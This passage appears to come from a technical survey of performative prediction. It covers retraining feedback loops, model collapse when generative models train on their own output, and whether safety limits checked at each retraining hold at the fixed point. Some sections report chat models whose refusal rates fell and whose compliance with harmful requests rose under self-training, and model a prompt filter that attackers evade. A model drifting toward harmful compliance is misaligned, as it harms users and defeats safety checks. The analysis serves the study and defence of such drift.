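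In their credit simulation, five applicants at a time adjusted partway to the current model. The models converged, though slightly more slowly when applicants adjusted in smaller steps. In a second test, which used the one-number example with a = 0.1, a slower population gave a smaller error, but this comes from how they simulated memory. Each observation was a weighted average of the previous one and a new draw. With a weight of 0.1 on the new draw, the observations had a nineteenth of the draw's variance. Real applicants don't become less varied because they respond slowly.

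*Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (Liu, Li and Wai, 2024) seeks the performative optimum instead of the stable point. Its method deploys a slightly perturbed model, observes the loss, and moves away from perturbations that gave a high loss. The measured loss includes the population's response, so the operator doesn't need to know the distribution map. The guarantee covers only points where the performative loss is flat, which may be local optima or worse.

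The two timescales in the title are those of the perturbation and the model's step, not those of the model and the population. Over k periods, the perturbation shrinks like k^(−1/6) and the step shrinks faster, like k^(−2/3). The number of deployments in each period grows slowly, and the later ones in a period count for more because the population has had longer to adjust.

This requires a very large number of observations. A model with d parameters needs about d²/δ³ of them, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, to bring the expected squared gradient down to δ. For five parameters and δ = 0.01, that is 25 million observations, each with its own deployment. About 50,000 would be enough if the data did not depend on the model. The difference arises because an operator can't test two models on the same observation when the model changes the observation.

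In a pricing simulation with five goods, the method came close to the highest possible revenue. For a good with a demand of 5 − 0.5θ at price θ, revenue peaks at 12.5 when the price is 5. Gradient steps that ignore how demand responds to price move toward a price of 10, where nobody buys. In a test with flat points at −2, 0 and 4, the method started at 6 and reached the optimum at 4, so the test doesn't show whether it can escape a poor local optimum.

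### When outside conditions move the target

How closely retraining can follow a moving stable point depends partly on the share w of the data that comes from outside causes. Lee and Zrnic prove that a full refit multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − w)ρ. If the stable point moves by at most Δ per round, the tracking error eventually stays within

Δ/[1 − (1 − w)ρ].

Outside data can therefore make a divergent loop converge. At ρ = 1.2, a share of outside data above one sixth is enough. But if the outside data drifts, a larger share makes the stable point move more. In the table, a bank refits every round while the default rate in the outside data rises by 0.1 percentage points a round.

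| Outside share w | Long-run lag in points, a = 0.5 | Long-run lag in points, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Diverges |
| 0.25 | 0.064 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

More outside influence increases the model's lag behind the stable point under the weaker feedback and reduces it under the stronger. In both cases the lag is w × 0.1/[1 − (1 − w)a]². The bracketed term is squared because feedback both amplifies the stable point's movement and slows the model's approach to it.

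Lee and Zrnic tested retraining on data from 30,000 credit card customers with a simulated response, and measured the total excess loss relative to the moving stable points. When the outside part jumped at random every round, the loss was smaller if its share faded quickly. When the outside part stayed fixed, a larger share gave a smaller loss. A share of 1 was best, which is unsurprising because it leaves no feedback.

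### Choosing the interval

Suppose an operator fully refits on the latest data every n rounds, and the population closes a fraction κ of its gap each round. If a refit leaves the model a distance e from the stable point, the mean outcome starts at that distance and moves towards ae. After n rounds it has reached

[a + (1 − a)(1 − κ)ⁿ]e,

and this is the model's next error. The table gives the factor in brackets for κ = 0.2.

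| Rounds between refits | a = 0.5 | a = −0.5 | a = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.27 | −0.95 |
| 5 | 0.66 | −0.01 | −1.69 |
| 10 | 0.55 | −0.34 | −2.57 |
| Until settled | 0.50 | −0.50 | −3 |

When feedback is self-reinforcing and a is below 1, retraining converges at any interval, but longer intervals take fewer refits and more rounds. At a = 0.5, cutting the error tenfold takes 22 refits over 22 rounds when retraining every round, or 4 refits over 40 rounds when retraining every ten. For mild self-negating feedback, an intermediate interval is best. At a = −0.5, five rounds is almost ideal because the refit happens as the population passes the stable point. When a is below −1, there is a longest safe interval, which is three rounds at a = −3. An operator who can't retrain that often should make partial updates. Outside drift favors a shorter interval because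 the target moves further between refits, while sampling noise favors a longer one.

The operator can estimate both κ and a by leaving one model in place for a few rounds. Suppose the city raises its forecast by 4 minutes once delays have settled, and the mean delay then falls by 2, 1.6 and 1.28 minutes in successive weeks. Each change is 0.8 times the last, so κ is 0.2 and the total fall will be 2/0.2 = 10 minutes. Dividing the total change in delay by the change in the forecast gives a = −10/4 = −2.5. Roadworks in the same weeks would distort the estimate, so the city should repeat it if it can.

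If the data keep moving in one direction while the model stays the same, the population hasn't settled, and a refit will capture only part of its response. Waves that last several rounds, like the five-week swings at η = κ = 0.6, suggest that the model and population keep adjusting to each other's earlier changes. The remedy is smaller steps. If successive changes alternate in sign and start to grow after the operator lengthens the interval, the interval is too long.

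An operator can also misjudge the feedback when successive changes shrink smoothly. At a = −3 and κ = 0.2, refitting every round makes each change 0.2 times the last, with the same sign. Dividing successive changes to estimate a would then give 0.2, which looks like weak self-reinforcing feedback. The calculated stable point would still be correct, but an operator who trusted this estimate might switch to refitting every five rounds to save money, and the loop would diverge. Hardt also derives limits on what can be inferred from a retraining history when the feedback varies over time.

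## Keeping a generative model stable when it trains on its own output

A credit model changes its future training data indirectly, by changing what borrowers do, whereas the output of a text or image generator can itself become training data. People post generated text and pictures online, and developers collect web pages to train the next version. Before 2022 hardly any web pages contained AI-generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates from a sample of more than five million pages that almost a quarter did by August 2026. The share was lower on government and university sites.

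The distribution D(θ) is now a mixture. A share r of the data comes from the real world, and the rest comes from the model. If θ is the mean of the model's outputs and μ is the real mean, refitting gives

θ(t+1) = rμ + (1 − r)θ(t).

This is the one-number example with a = 1 − r, so the feedback is self-reinforcing but never stronger than 1. Without real data, a = 1, so every model is a stable point and nothing corrects sampling errors.

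### Refitting a Gaussian to its own samples

Suppose the model is a normal distribution that starts with the real mean and variance σ². Each round, the developer draws n samples from it and fits a new mean and variance by maximum likelihood, which divides the sum of squared deviations by n. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the mean of the model that produced them. The expected variance therefore shrinks by a factor of (n − 1)/n each round, and after t rounds it is

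((n − 1)/n)ᵗ × σ².

With n = 100, the variance halves in 69 rounds, while the mean drifts randomly. The mean's expected squared distance from the real mean and the expected variance always add up to σ². The model ends up producing a single value, typically about one standard deviation from the real mean.

Dividing by n − 1 keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent the collapse. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that the expected standard deviation still shrinks to zero, though more slowly when n is large. The average variance across runs stays at σ² only because a few runs have a huge variance while the variance of nearly all the others shrinks.

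Real data stops the decay. If each sample is real with probability r, the expected variance under maximum likelihood settles at

σ² × [1 − 1/(n − (n − 1)(1 − r)²)].

| Real share r | Long-run expected variance, n = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 66% of σ² |
| 10% | 95% of σ² |
| 50% | 98.7% of σ² |
| 100% | 99% of σ² |

### How much real data is enough

Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this decay, called model collapse, in 2024. As *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts, they distinguished two stages. The model first loses the rare cases in the data, and later its outputs narrow until they no longer reflect the original data. This collapse occurs when each generation's output replaces all earlier data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) retrained a code-writing model this way for ten generations, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose steadily.

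Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining on a mixture is stable under two conditions. The share of real data must be large enough, and the first model must be close to the best model of its type, which must itself fit the real data well. Their proof allowed at most one third generated data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, removed this limit for models that fit well enough. Let λ be the ratio of generated to real data, and let m measure how badly the best model of its type fits the real data, relative to the curvature of the likelihood. If m is below 1 and λ is below 1/(2m), a model that starts close enough converges to the best one, and its error shrinks each round by a factor of about

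λ(1 + m)/(1 + λ(1 − m)).

If m is 0, any finite λ works, and the factor is the generated share of the data. The developer can use up to five generated items per real one if m is 0.1, but only one if m is 0.5.

A stable loop can still settle in the wrong place if each fit makes a systematic error. If every fit shifts the mean by b, the loop settles at μ + b/r, where μ is the true mean and r is the share of real data in each round. With 10% real data, the final error is therefore ten times that of a single fit. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses image generators that work by removing noise step by step. Stopping that process early causes a systematic error that is enough to make the model drift away from the real data, even with a fixed share of fresh data in each round.

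### When the first model's influence fades

Hardt treats a language model as a set of probabilities for the next word in each context, and assumes enough data to fit them exactly. If a share r(t) of the training data in round t is real, retraining multiplies the gap between the model's probabilities and those in real data by 1 − r(t). With a fixed share r, the gap after t rounds is (1 − r)ᵗ times its original size. The share can also fall over time. As long as every round includes some generated data, the first model's influence fades completely if and only if the real shares add up to infinity.

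For example, if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the initial gap remains after 99 rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never shrinks below half its initial size.

Developers usually keep old data as well. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on test stories rose. When they added the output to the existing data, the error stayed level or fell. For image models, the error still rose slowly even when they kept the old data, and generated faces lost details such as glasses.

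The Gaussian example shows why keeping old data helps. With equal batches, the batch added in round k makes up 1/k of the pool, so its sampling error adds at most σ²/(nk²) to the variance of the mean. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, the mean squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first fit. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the pool with an equally large set of newly generated data, performance still degraded, though more slowly, so the size of the pool alone doesn't give this protection.

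The drawback is that old generated data dilute new real data. Hardt proves that if every round adds the same amounts of real and generated data to the pool, the first model's error after t rounds falls only roughly in proportion to t^(−r), where r is the real share of each addition. At r = 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rounds. It takes only seven more rounds if the developer trains only on fresh real data and the latest model's output.

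Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, add sampling noise to this picture. They fit a normal distribution to a growing pool in which nobody knows which samples are real. The fit converges to the truth exactly when the sum

Σ (new real samples expected in round t)/(size of the pool after round t)

is infinite, which is also Hardt's condition for accumulated data. With equal batches, a real share that falls like 1/ln t is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not. With no new real data at all, the mean squared error stays between one and two times that of the first fit.

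However, convergence can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the mean squared error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as it would with real data alone. At 90% generated, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. In one simulation at 90%, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. After a million samples, the fit was about as accurate as one from a hundred real samples, although the pool contained roughly 100,000 real ones. Reliably detecting generated data would therefore be very valuable.

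Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on pooled data. Whenever the pool included any real data, the generator improved on its first version. When the share of generated data was high, though, the improvement eventually stopped, which their theory doesn't predict. Systematic errors in each fit could explain this.

*Context Collapse* cites a much more pessimistic result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This can happen if the generated data always come from the same flawed source, because more data then never removes the flaw. In the Gaussian loop, by contrast, the generator improves along with the pool.

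### When people choose which outputs to keep

The generated content on the web has usually been selected by people. Image services, for example, often show a user four versions of a picture, and the user keeps one. Ferbach and colleagues model this by assuming that a user picks among K outputs with probabilities proportional to e^(reward), where the reward measures how much the user likes an output. They prove that retraining only on the chosen outputs raises the average of e^(reward) every round, until only the best-liked outputs remain. Retraining therefore optimises for the rewards even though the developer never sees them.

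Suppose a generator produces two styles of picture equally often, and users who see one of each choose style A 60% of the time. If A's current share is p, its share after the next round is

p² + 1.2p(1 − p).

Style A's share rises from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65% over the first three rounds, then reaches 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. Style B nearly disappears, although users prefer it in 40% of direct comparisons. If 10% of the training data is real and split equally between the two styles, A's share settles at 79%. With half the data real, it settles at 55%. Real data therefore preserves some variety, but the model no longer settles at the real distribution.

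Users' tastes may also move towards what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that any sufficiently distinct output can then take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead. The end point depends on the start, as with the event that people attend only if they expect a crowd. Enough real data leaves only one end point, but the proof requires a lot of it. By the paper's bound, one round of selection can magnify a difference between two models more than sixfold. The proof therefore guarantees that the loop contracts only if less than one sixth of the training data is generated, even if users choose almost at random. This limit is probably much stricter than necessary.

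Malicious users can also exploit the selection of outputs for retraining. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from these users.

### Bias and refusals over successive generations

A model can keep its general quality while a property that matters for safety gets worse. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model for five rounds on biographies it had written. After each round, they tested how well it recognised the professions of men and women in real biographies. Their gap score is the squared difference between the success rates for men and women, averaged over 28 professions. The table also gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

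| Round | Gap, continuing real openings | MMLU, % | Gap, writing from three examples | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

The gap widened in the first round, when MMLU had hardly changed, so it was an earlier warning sign. Perplexity gave no warning. With real openings it improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's training text, which the model had largely written itself. In the version with three examples, the gap later returned almost to its original value, but by then the model's MMLU score was at chance. A small gap can therefore mean that the model has become worse for everyone.

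*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) tracked gender bias through three generations of synthetic instructions. The bias settled at the same level regardless of where it started. This is consistent with a single stable fixed point, though three generations are limited evidence.

A model that trains on its own output can also come to refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026), three small chat models trained for 500 steps on tasks they had generated themselves. Their refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a much larger change in two models that repeatedly learned from their own outputs. Compliance with harmful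 requests rose from 26% to 94% in one and from 31% to 97% in the other. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers selected the training stage with the highest harm scores.

Harmful training data is probably not the main cause. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined the data one model had generated for itself and concluded that the model was unlikely to have learned unsafe behaviour from it. Hardt's theorem suggests another explanation. It applies to each context separately, and only if that context keeps appearing in the data. A pool of self-generated maths problems contains no fresh examples of refusals, so nothing restores the behaviour if training on maths weakens it. A developer should therefore calculate the share of real data for each behaviour that matters, because the overall share can be high even when the share for refusals is zero.

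Small changes in refusal rates are also hard to measure. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran the same test three times on the same saved models, with 200 answers per model. The measured change in the refusal rate was −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points, and only the second was statistically significant. The 25-point drop in the three chat models is too large to dismiss as measurement noise, but a developer who sees a drop of five or ten points should repeat the test on both versions of the model before acting on it.

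## Checking whether a safety limit met at each retraining holds at the fixed point

A developer can test a new chat model only on prompts people sent to earlier models, and a city can check a new traffic forecast only against delays that the old forecast helped cause. Let H(θ; φ) be the average harm of model θ on the data that model φ induces, and let c be the limit on that harm. Before releasing θ(t+1), the operator can measure H(θ(t+1); θ(t)), but after the release the average harm is H(θ(t+1); θ(t+1)).

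### How far the outcome can differ from the check

Suppose that moving a data point by one unit changes its harm by at most L_h. Replacing θ by θ′ moves the data by at most ε‖θ′ − θ‖ on average, so

|H(θ′; θ′) − H(θ′; θ)| ≤ L_h ε‖θ′ − θ‖.

In the traffic example, ε is 0.5, and L_h is 1 because the harm is the delay itself. The bound is exact here, since cutting the forecast by 1.5 minutes raised the delay by 0.75 minutes.

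An operator who knows both constants can add the gap to the check and release θ′ only if

H(θ′; θ) + L_h ε‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ c.

Every release then meets the limit, even if retraining never converges. *Performative Risk Control* uses such a guard term for a single decision threshold. It measures sensitivity on the losses instead of the raw data, so one number replaces L_h ε, and changes in the data that don't affect the harm don't count. In its credit simulation, this number was at most 1.38 and the limit was 0.3, so to move the threshold by 0.05, the bank would need a harm of at most 0.231 on the old data. A guard needs an upper bound on sensitivity, but deployments reveal only lower bounds. There was some slack in the simulation, where a guard of 0.5 still kept the final risk within the limit.

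*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a car near a pedestrian. The car stays out of a zone around the pedestrian's predicted path. Before each change of driving policy, the method allows for the largest shift in the pedestrian's path that the change could cause.

The bound is useless for a harm that either happens or doesn't, such as a delay of more than ten minutes, because a tiny change in the data can determine whether it happens, which makes L_h infinite. The total variation distance works instead because it limits how much the probability of any event can change. If this distance is at most L‖θ′ − θ‖, the probability of harm also changes by at most that amount.

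*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* applies this to prediction sets, which are ranges meant to contain the true outcome in, say, 90% of cases. If the operator calibrates them on data that the deployed model induced, their coverage at the stable point falls below the target by at most L times the model's distance from that point. In a credit simulation, ranges calibrated on historical data fell well below 90% coverage as applicants manipulated their features more. Ranges calibrated on data induced by the deployed model stayed close to 90%, but had to be wider.

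There is no gap if the limit concerns only the model. *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints* (Yan and Cao, 2023) gives the example of an investor who caps the share of money in any one asset. The investments may move the market, but they can't change whether the portfolio respects the cap. An operator who can restate a limit in this form should do so, but whether a limit on delays or successful attacks is met depends on what people do.

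### How violations shrink when retraining contracts

Once a model has passed the check, its harm after release can exceed c by at most L_h ε times the latest change of model. Suppose each change is at most q times the previous one, with q below 1, and let Δ be the size of the first change. The excess after the release of θ(t+1) is then at most

L_h ε qᵗ Δ,

and all the excesses together add up to at most L_h ε Δ/(1 − q). Violations fade geometrically, and their total is finite however long the loop runs. Whether that total is acceptable depends on the harm. A city may tolerate a few weeks of longer delays, but a hospital could not accept the same reasoning for deaths.

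With ordinary full retraining, q is the feedback ratio ρ. This changes when the operator enforces the limit at each refit, because deployment then also moves the limit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study refits under a linear limit that the operator re-estimates from the latest data. They prove convergence if

εβ/γ + Lε_g < 1.

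The first term is ρ. In the second term, ε_g measures how strongly deployment moves the data that set the limit, and L here is the most the refitted model can move per unit change in the limit.

Their one-line example, put in terms of a bank's reserves, shows why ρ alone isn't enough. The bank keeps its reserves x as low as possible while covering expected losses. Larger reserves encourage riskier lending, so expected losses are b times the reserves, and each round the bank sets x(t+1) = bx(t). The quantity it minimises, x², doesn't depend on the data, so ρ is 0. Yet at b = 1.5 the reserves go from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. Each new level covers the losses expected under the previous one, so every check passes, but it also raises expected losses again, and the shortfall grows by half each round.

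Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation on San Francisco parking records, with an invented response in which drivers park for less time as the price rises. A limit tied total parking time to the price. Retraining converged in a few rounds when the response was weak and diverged when it was strong. With their settings, the condition guarantees convergence when the response's sensitivity is below about 0.48. Whenever the limit determines the price, each retraining multiplies the price error by −2 times the sensitivity, so divergence starts at 0.5, just above the guaranteed range.

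### Why a loop that converges meets the limit

Suppose that

1. the models converge to some θ*,
2. each new model meets the limit on its predecessor's data, and
3. H is continuous in both the model and the data-inducing model.

Then θ* meets the limit on its own data: H(θ*; θ*) ≤ c.

Since the models converge, θ(t+1) and θ(t) both approach θ*. By continuity, H(θ(t+1); θ(t)) approaches H(θ*; θ*). Each H(θ(t+1); θ(t)) is at most c, and a sequence that never exceeds c can't converge to a number above it, so H(θ*; θ*) is also at most c.

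If the harm also changes by at most M per unit change in the model on fixed data, then for every round t

H(θ*; θ*) ≤ c + M‖θ(t+1) − θ*‖ + L_h ε‖θ(t) − θ*‖.

The last two terms go to zero as retraining converges. Until then, their size indicates how much a single passed check can establish about the fixed point.

The proof does not depend on the loss, convexity or ρ, so it covers a neural network or a partial update as well as full retraining, provided the sequence of models converges. Condition 2 is also stronger than necessary, because it is enough for infinitely many checks to pass. If the city's limit were exactly 2 minutes, every other forecast would pass the check, and the loop would settle at a delay of 2 minutes, which meets the limit. With the limit of 1.8 minutes from the first example, the forecast of 1.5 passes and every later one fails. If a loop converges to an unsafe fixed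 point, every check fails from some retraining onward, so an operator who keeps checking will find out.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, offer a guarantee of this type for vehicles that avoid each other. After each round they recalibrate the distance a vehicle must keep, and the guarantee applies to the distribution where the process settles. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that such a guarantee may never take effect, because convergence isn't assured. They are right, and even a loop that converges runs for many rounds before it gets close to that distribution.

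### A filter that passes every check and breaks the limit

Suppose a chat service filters out malicious requests. Its leniency u, between 0 and 1, is the share of them that gets through. Attackers try more often when more attempts succeed, so the attack volume is 0.5uᵏ, where k measures how strongly they respond. Harm is volume times leniency, and the service caps it at 0.1. Because a lenient filter also blocks fewer legitimate users, the service picks the largest u that meets the cap on the last recorded volume:

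u(t+1) = min(1, 0.2/u(t)ᵏ).

The table starts both cases from a leniency of 0.5.

| Round | u, k = 0.5 | Harm at check | Harm after release | u, k = 2 | Harm at check | Harm after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.177 | 0.50 | – | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.31 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 1.00 | 0.049 | 0.500 |
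| 4 | 0.35 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.500 |

As long as the leniency u stays below 1, each retraining multiplies the difference between ln u and its fixed-point value by −k. For k below 1 the loop therefore converges, and the harm settles at exactly 0.1, as the theorem implies. At k = 2 the oscillations grow until u reaches 1, after which it alternates between 1 and 0.2.

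At a leniency of 0.2, attackers mostly give up. Attacks are then so rare at the next check that removing the filter altogether appears to cause a harm of only 0.02, a fifth of the cap. The attackers then return, and the actual harm is 0.5, five times the cap. This happens at every second release, and the average harm over the cycle is 0.25. All the checks pass, the response is smooth, and a leniency of 0.585 would meet the cap exactly, but the retraining does not converge.

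Here the gap between check and outcome has an exact form:

harm after release = harm at check × (u(t+1)/u(t))ᵏ.

Only increases in leniency are dangerous. If the service never raises u by more than 5% at a time and lowers the cap in its check to 0.09, the harm at k = 2 stays below 0.09 × 1.05², or about 0.0992, at every release. Relying on this bound requires knowing that k is at most 2.

Moving halfway to the refit also works at k = 2, but every second update fails the check. The leniency goes from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.58, and converges to 0.585. The harm after release peaks at 0.137 and settles at the cap. The failures occur when the refit is stricter than the current filter, because the service then moves only half as far as it must to meet the cap on its latest data. They shrink with each cycle. An auditor who counted failed checks would still rank this rule below the one that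 exceeds the cap fivefold.

### Jumps, noise, missing data and drift

Even when retraining converges, a safety limit met at every round can fail at the fixed point if the response jumps there. Suppose the attack volume is 0.1 when leniency is below 0.5, and 0.5 when leniency is 0.5 or more. The service moves its leniency halfway towards 0.5 each round, through 0.4, 0.45, 0.475 and so on. Harm stays below 0.05, so every check passes and every release is safe. But at a leniency of 0.5, which the sequence converges to, the harm is 0.25. The service would discover this when it rounded its setting to 0.5.

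The harm measure can jump even if people respond smoothly. Binny and Dixit assume that the distance their vehicles must keep, a quantile of past prediction errors, changes at most in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between datasets. Suppose just over 90% of errors are 1 metre and the rest are 5 metres, so the 90% quantile is 1 metre. Moving 0.1% of the errors from 1 metre to 5 can raise the quantile to 5 metres, although the data move by only 0.004 metres on average. The constant of proportionality they suggest is at most 1, but here it would have to be at least 1,000. Their assumption is reasonable only if errors near the quantile are common enough to leave no gap like the one between 1 and 5 metres.

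With noisy data, the models keep fluctuating, and a model may pass a check by luck. If the true harm rate is 11% and the limit is 10%, a check on 400 cases passes about a quarter of the time. Feedback makes this worse for a service that always sets its filter exactly at the cap. At k = 0.5, a 5% error in the measured volume makes the harm vary by about 9% around the cap in the long run, so the service exceeds the cap roughly half the time. Statistical certificates allow for sampling error by requiring a margin.

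When a check uses unrepresentative data, its failure is harder to notice because the loop can still converge. If the service records only 60% of attacks, the loop settles where the recorded harm is 0.1 and the true harm is 0.167. Selective labels and data collected before a slow population has finished responding cause the same problem.

The check may also use predictions in place of outcomes. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) examines a rule that equalised predicted outcomes between groups. On real income data, about a third of the original disparity remained in the true outcomes, although it appeared to be gone on every measure available at decision time. Collecting more data did not remove this disparity.

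Drift from outside causes can break a limit even without retraining. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) points out that an unchanged classifier can lose demographic parity, meaning equal acceptance rates across groups. Suppose a bank accepts 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. If half of each group would repay, it accepts 50% of each group. If a recession then lowers the repayment rate in one group to 30%, the bank accepts only 38% of that group. A limit on error rates would still hold, because the bank still accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't.

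In the filter example, steady drift also makes the total violation infinite. If attacks grow by 3% a round for outside reasons and k is 0.5, the service keeps tightening its filter but always sets it using the previous round's attack volume, so the harm stays about 2% above the cap for as long as the growth lasts.

### Performative scenario optimization

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies limits that allow at most a set share p of cases to go wrong. The operator wants the decision x that minimizes an objective f(x) while meeting the limit. The data affect whether x meets the limit, but not f(x). The paper calls x* a performative solution if it has the lowest f(x) of all decisions that meet the limit on the data x* itself induces. Retraining on that data returns x*, and x* meets the limit after deployment. In the filter example at k = 2, the performative solution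 is a leniency of 0.585, which retraining never reaches.

Let φ(x) be the cheapest decision that meets the limit on the data from x. If

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

with K below 1, retraining converges to a unique performative solution, by the same fixed-point theorem as for full retraining. Zhu and Han argue that K is smaller when decisions have less influence on the data, when the limit responds less steeply to the decision, when the cost curves more sharply, and when there is more spare margin.

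A spare margin of σ means that some fallback decision keeps the share of bad cases at or below p − σ, whatever decision is in force. Suppose the limit p is 10%, new data raise the share under the current decision to 11%, and the share changes linearly between the current decision and the fallback. If the fallback has a share of 5%, moving a sixth of the way to it brings the share back to 10%. If the fallback has a share of 9%, the operator must move halfway. With little margin, a small shift in the data forces a large change in the decision, which shifts the data again.

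This is a useful way to think about limits under feedback, but the proofs have serious gaps. The existence theorem relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that return a set of points. Kakutani's theorem requires each set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Zhu and Han don't show that the set of optimal decisions is convex, and in some cases it isn't.

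Suppose a patrol on a street can reach break-ins within 0.9 km of its post, and at least 90% of break-ins must be within reach. The centre has 80% of them, and the two ends, each 1 km from the centre, share the other 20%. The further the patrol stands to one side, the more burglars favour the opposite end. From the centre, the patrol reaches neither end and misses 20%. From a post to one side, it misses at least the opposite end, which now has more than 10%. So no post meets the limit on the break-ins it induces, although some post always meets it on the previous data. The patrol would move from side to side forever and pass the check at every retraining. If each group of break-ins is spread over a few metres and the patrol prefers to stay near the centre, this example meets all the theorem's stated conditions, so the theorem is false as stated.

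The derivation of K has a different problem. It bounds the squared distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) by a constant times ‖x − x′‖, so the distance itself is bounded only in proportion to the square root of ‖x − x′‖. If the constant is 1, a change of 0.0001 in the decision could change the response by 0.01, a hundred times as much. The stated assumptions therefore don't guarantee any finite K, and an operator would have to establish contraction in another way, as Wang and colleagues do for linear limits.

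To avoid modelling the population, Zhu and Han draw N cases from the current data and choose the decision with the lowest objective value among those acceptable in every case. For a suitable fixed N, this decision probably meets the limit on those data, but not necessarily on the data that follow its release. Their convergence theorem assumes that the decision approaches φ(x) as N grows. But as the decision has to be acceptable in more and more cases, its chance of error falls towards zero, even if the limit allows p to be 10%. For example, suppose the operator wants the smallest w such that wz is at least 1, where z is spread evenly between 1 and 2. With a tolerance of 10%, the answer is 0.91, but growing samples push it towards 1. If the loop settles, it will therefore tend to do so at a stricter decision than the limit requires. This is safer, but it would make a language-model filter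 block more legitimate requests.

Zhu and Han simulate such a filter. It represents each prompt as a vector ξ and uses a linear rule with weights w to separate malicious prompts (y = −1) from benign ones (y = +1). A prompt counts as correctly classified if its margin, y(w·ξ), is at least 1. Attackers rewrite their prompts after each update, and the service retrains on the results. The malicious prompts shifted after the first round, and the weights soon settled. Zhu and Han don't report how many malicious prompts got through after each release, which is the quantity the limit applies to.

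The attacker model also appears to have a sign error. As printed, it has attackers choose ξ to maximise y(w·ξ) minus the cost of rewriting. But the defender wants y(w·ξ) to be large, so these attackers make their prompts easier to block. Their response adds α‖w‖² to the margin, where α can be, for example, 1/(1 + ‖w‖).

Take malicious prompts that start half a unit on the correct side of the boundary. If attackers did nothing, the filter would need weights of size 2 to reach a margin of 1. Under the printed response, weights of size 1 are enough. With the sign reversed, so that attackers try to evade the filter, the margin is

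0.5‖w‖ − ‖w‖²/(1 + ‖w‖),

which never exceeds 0.09. Making the weights larger provokes more rewriting than it can offset, and no filter pointing in that direction meets the limit. If the simulation used the printed formula, its convergence is no evidence that a guardrail would settle against real attackers.

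## When enforcing a limit changes where retraining settles

Suppose the city in the traffic example tries to enforce its 1.8-minute limit on delay. Plain retraining settles at a forecast and a delay of 2 minutes, so the city pads the forecast to keep more drivers away. If it adds one minute to each refitted forecast, retraining settles at a forecast of 2.67 minutes and a delay of 1.67 minutes. The delay now meets the limit, but the fixed point has moved and the forecast is one minute too high.

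The city might prefer to add the minute only when the last delay exceeded 1.8 minutes. Then no fixed point exists, because adding the minute brings the delay below the limit, and the next forecast leaves it out. The forecasts eventually alternate between 3.33 and 1.33 minutes, with delays of 1.33 and 2.33 minutes respectively, whereas without the rule the delay never settled above 2.

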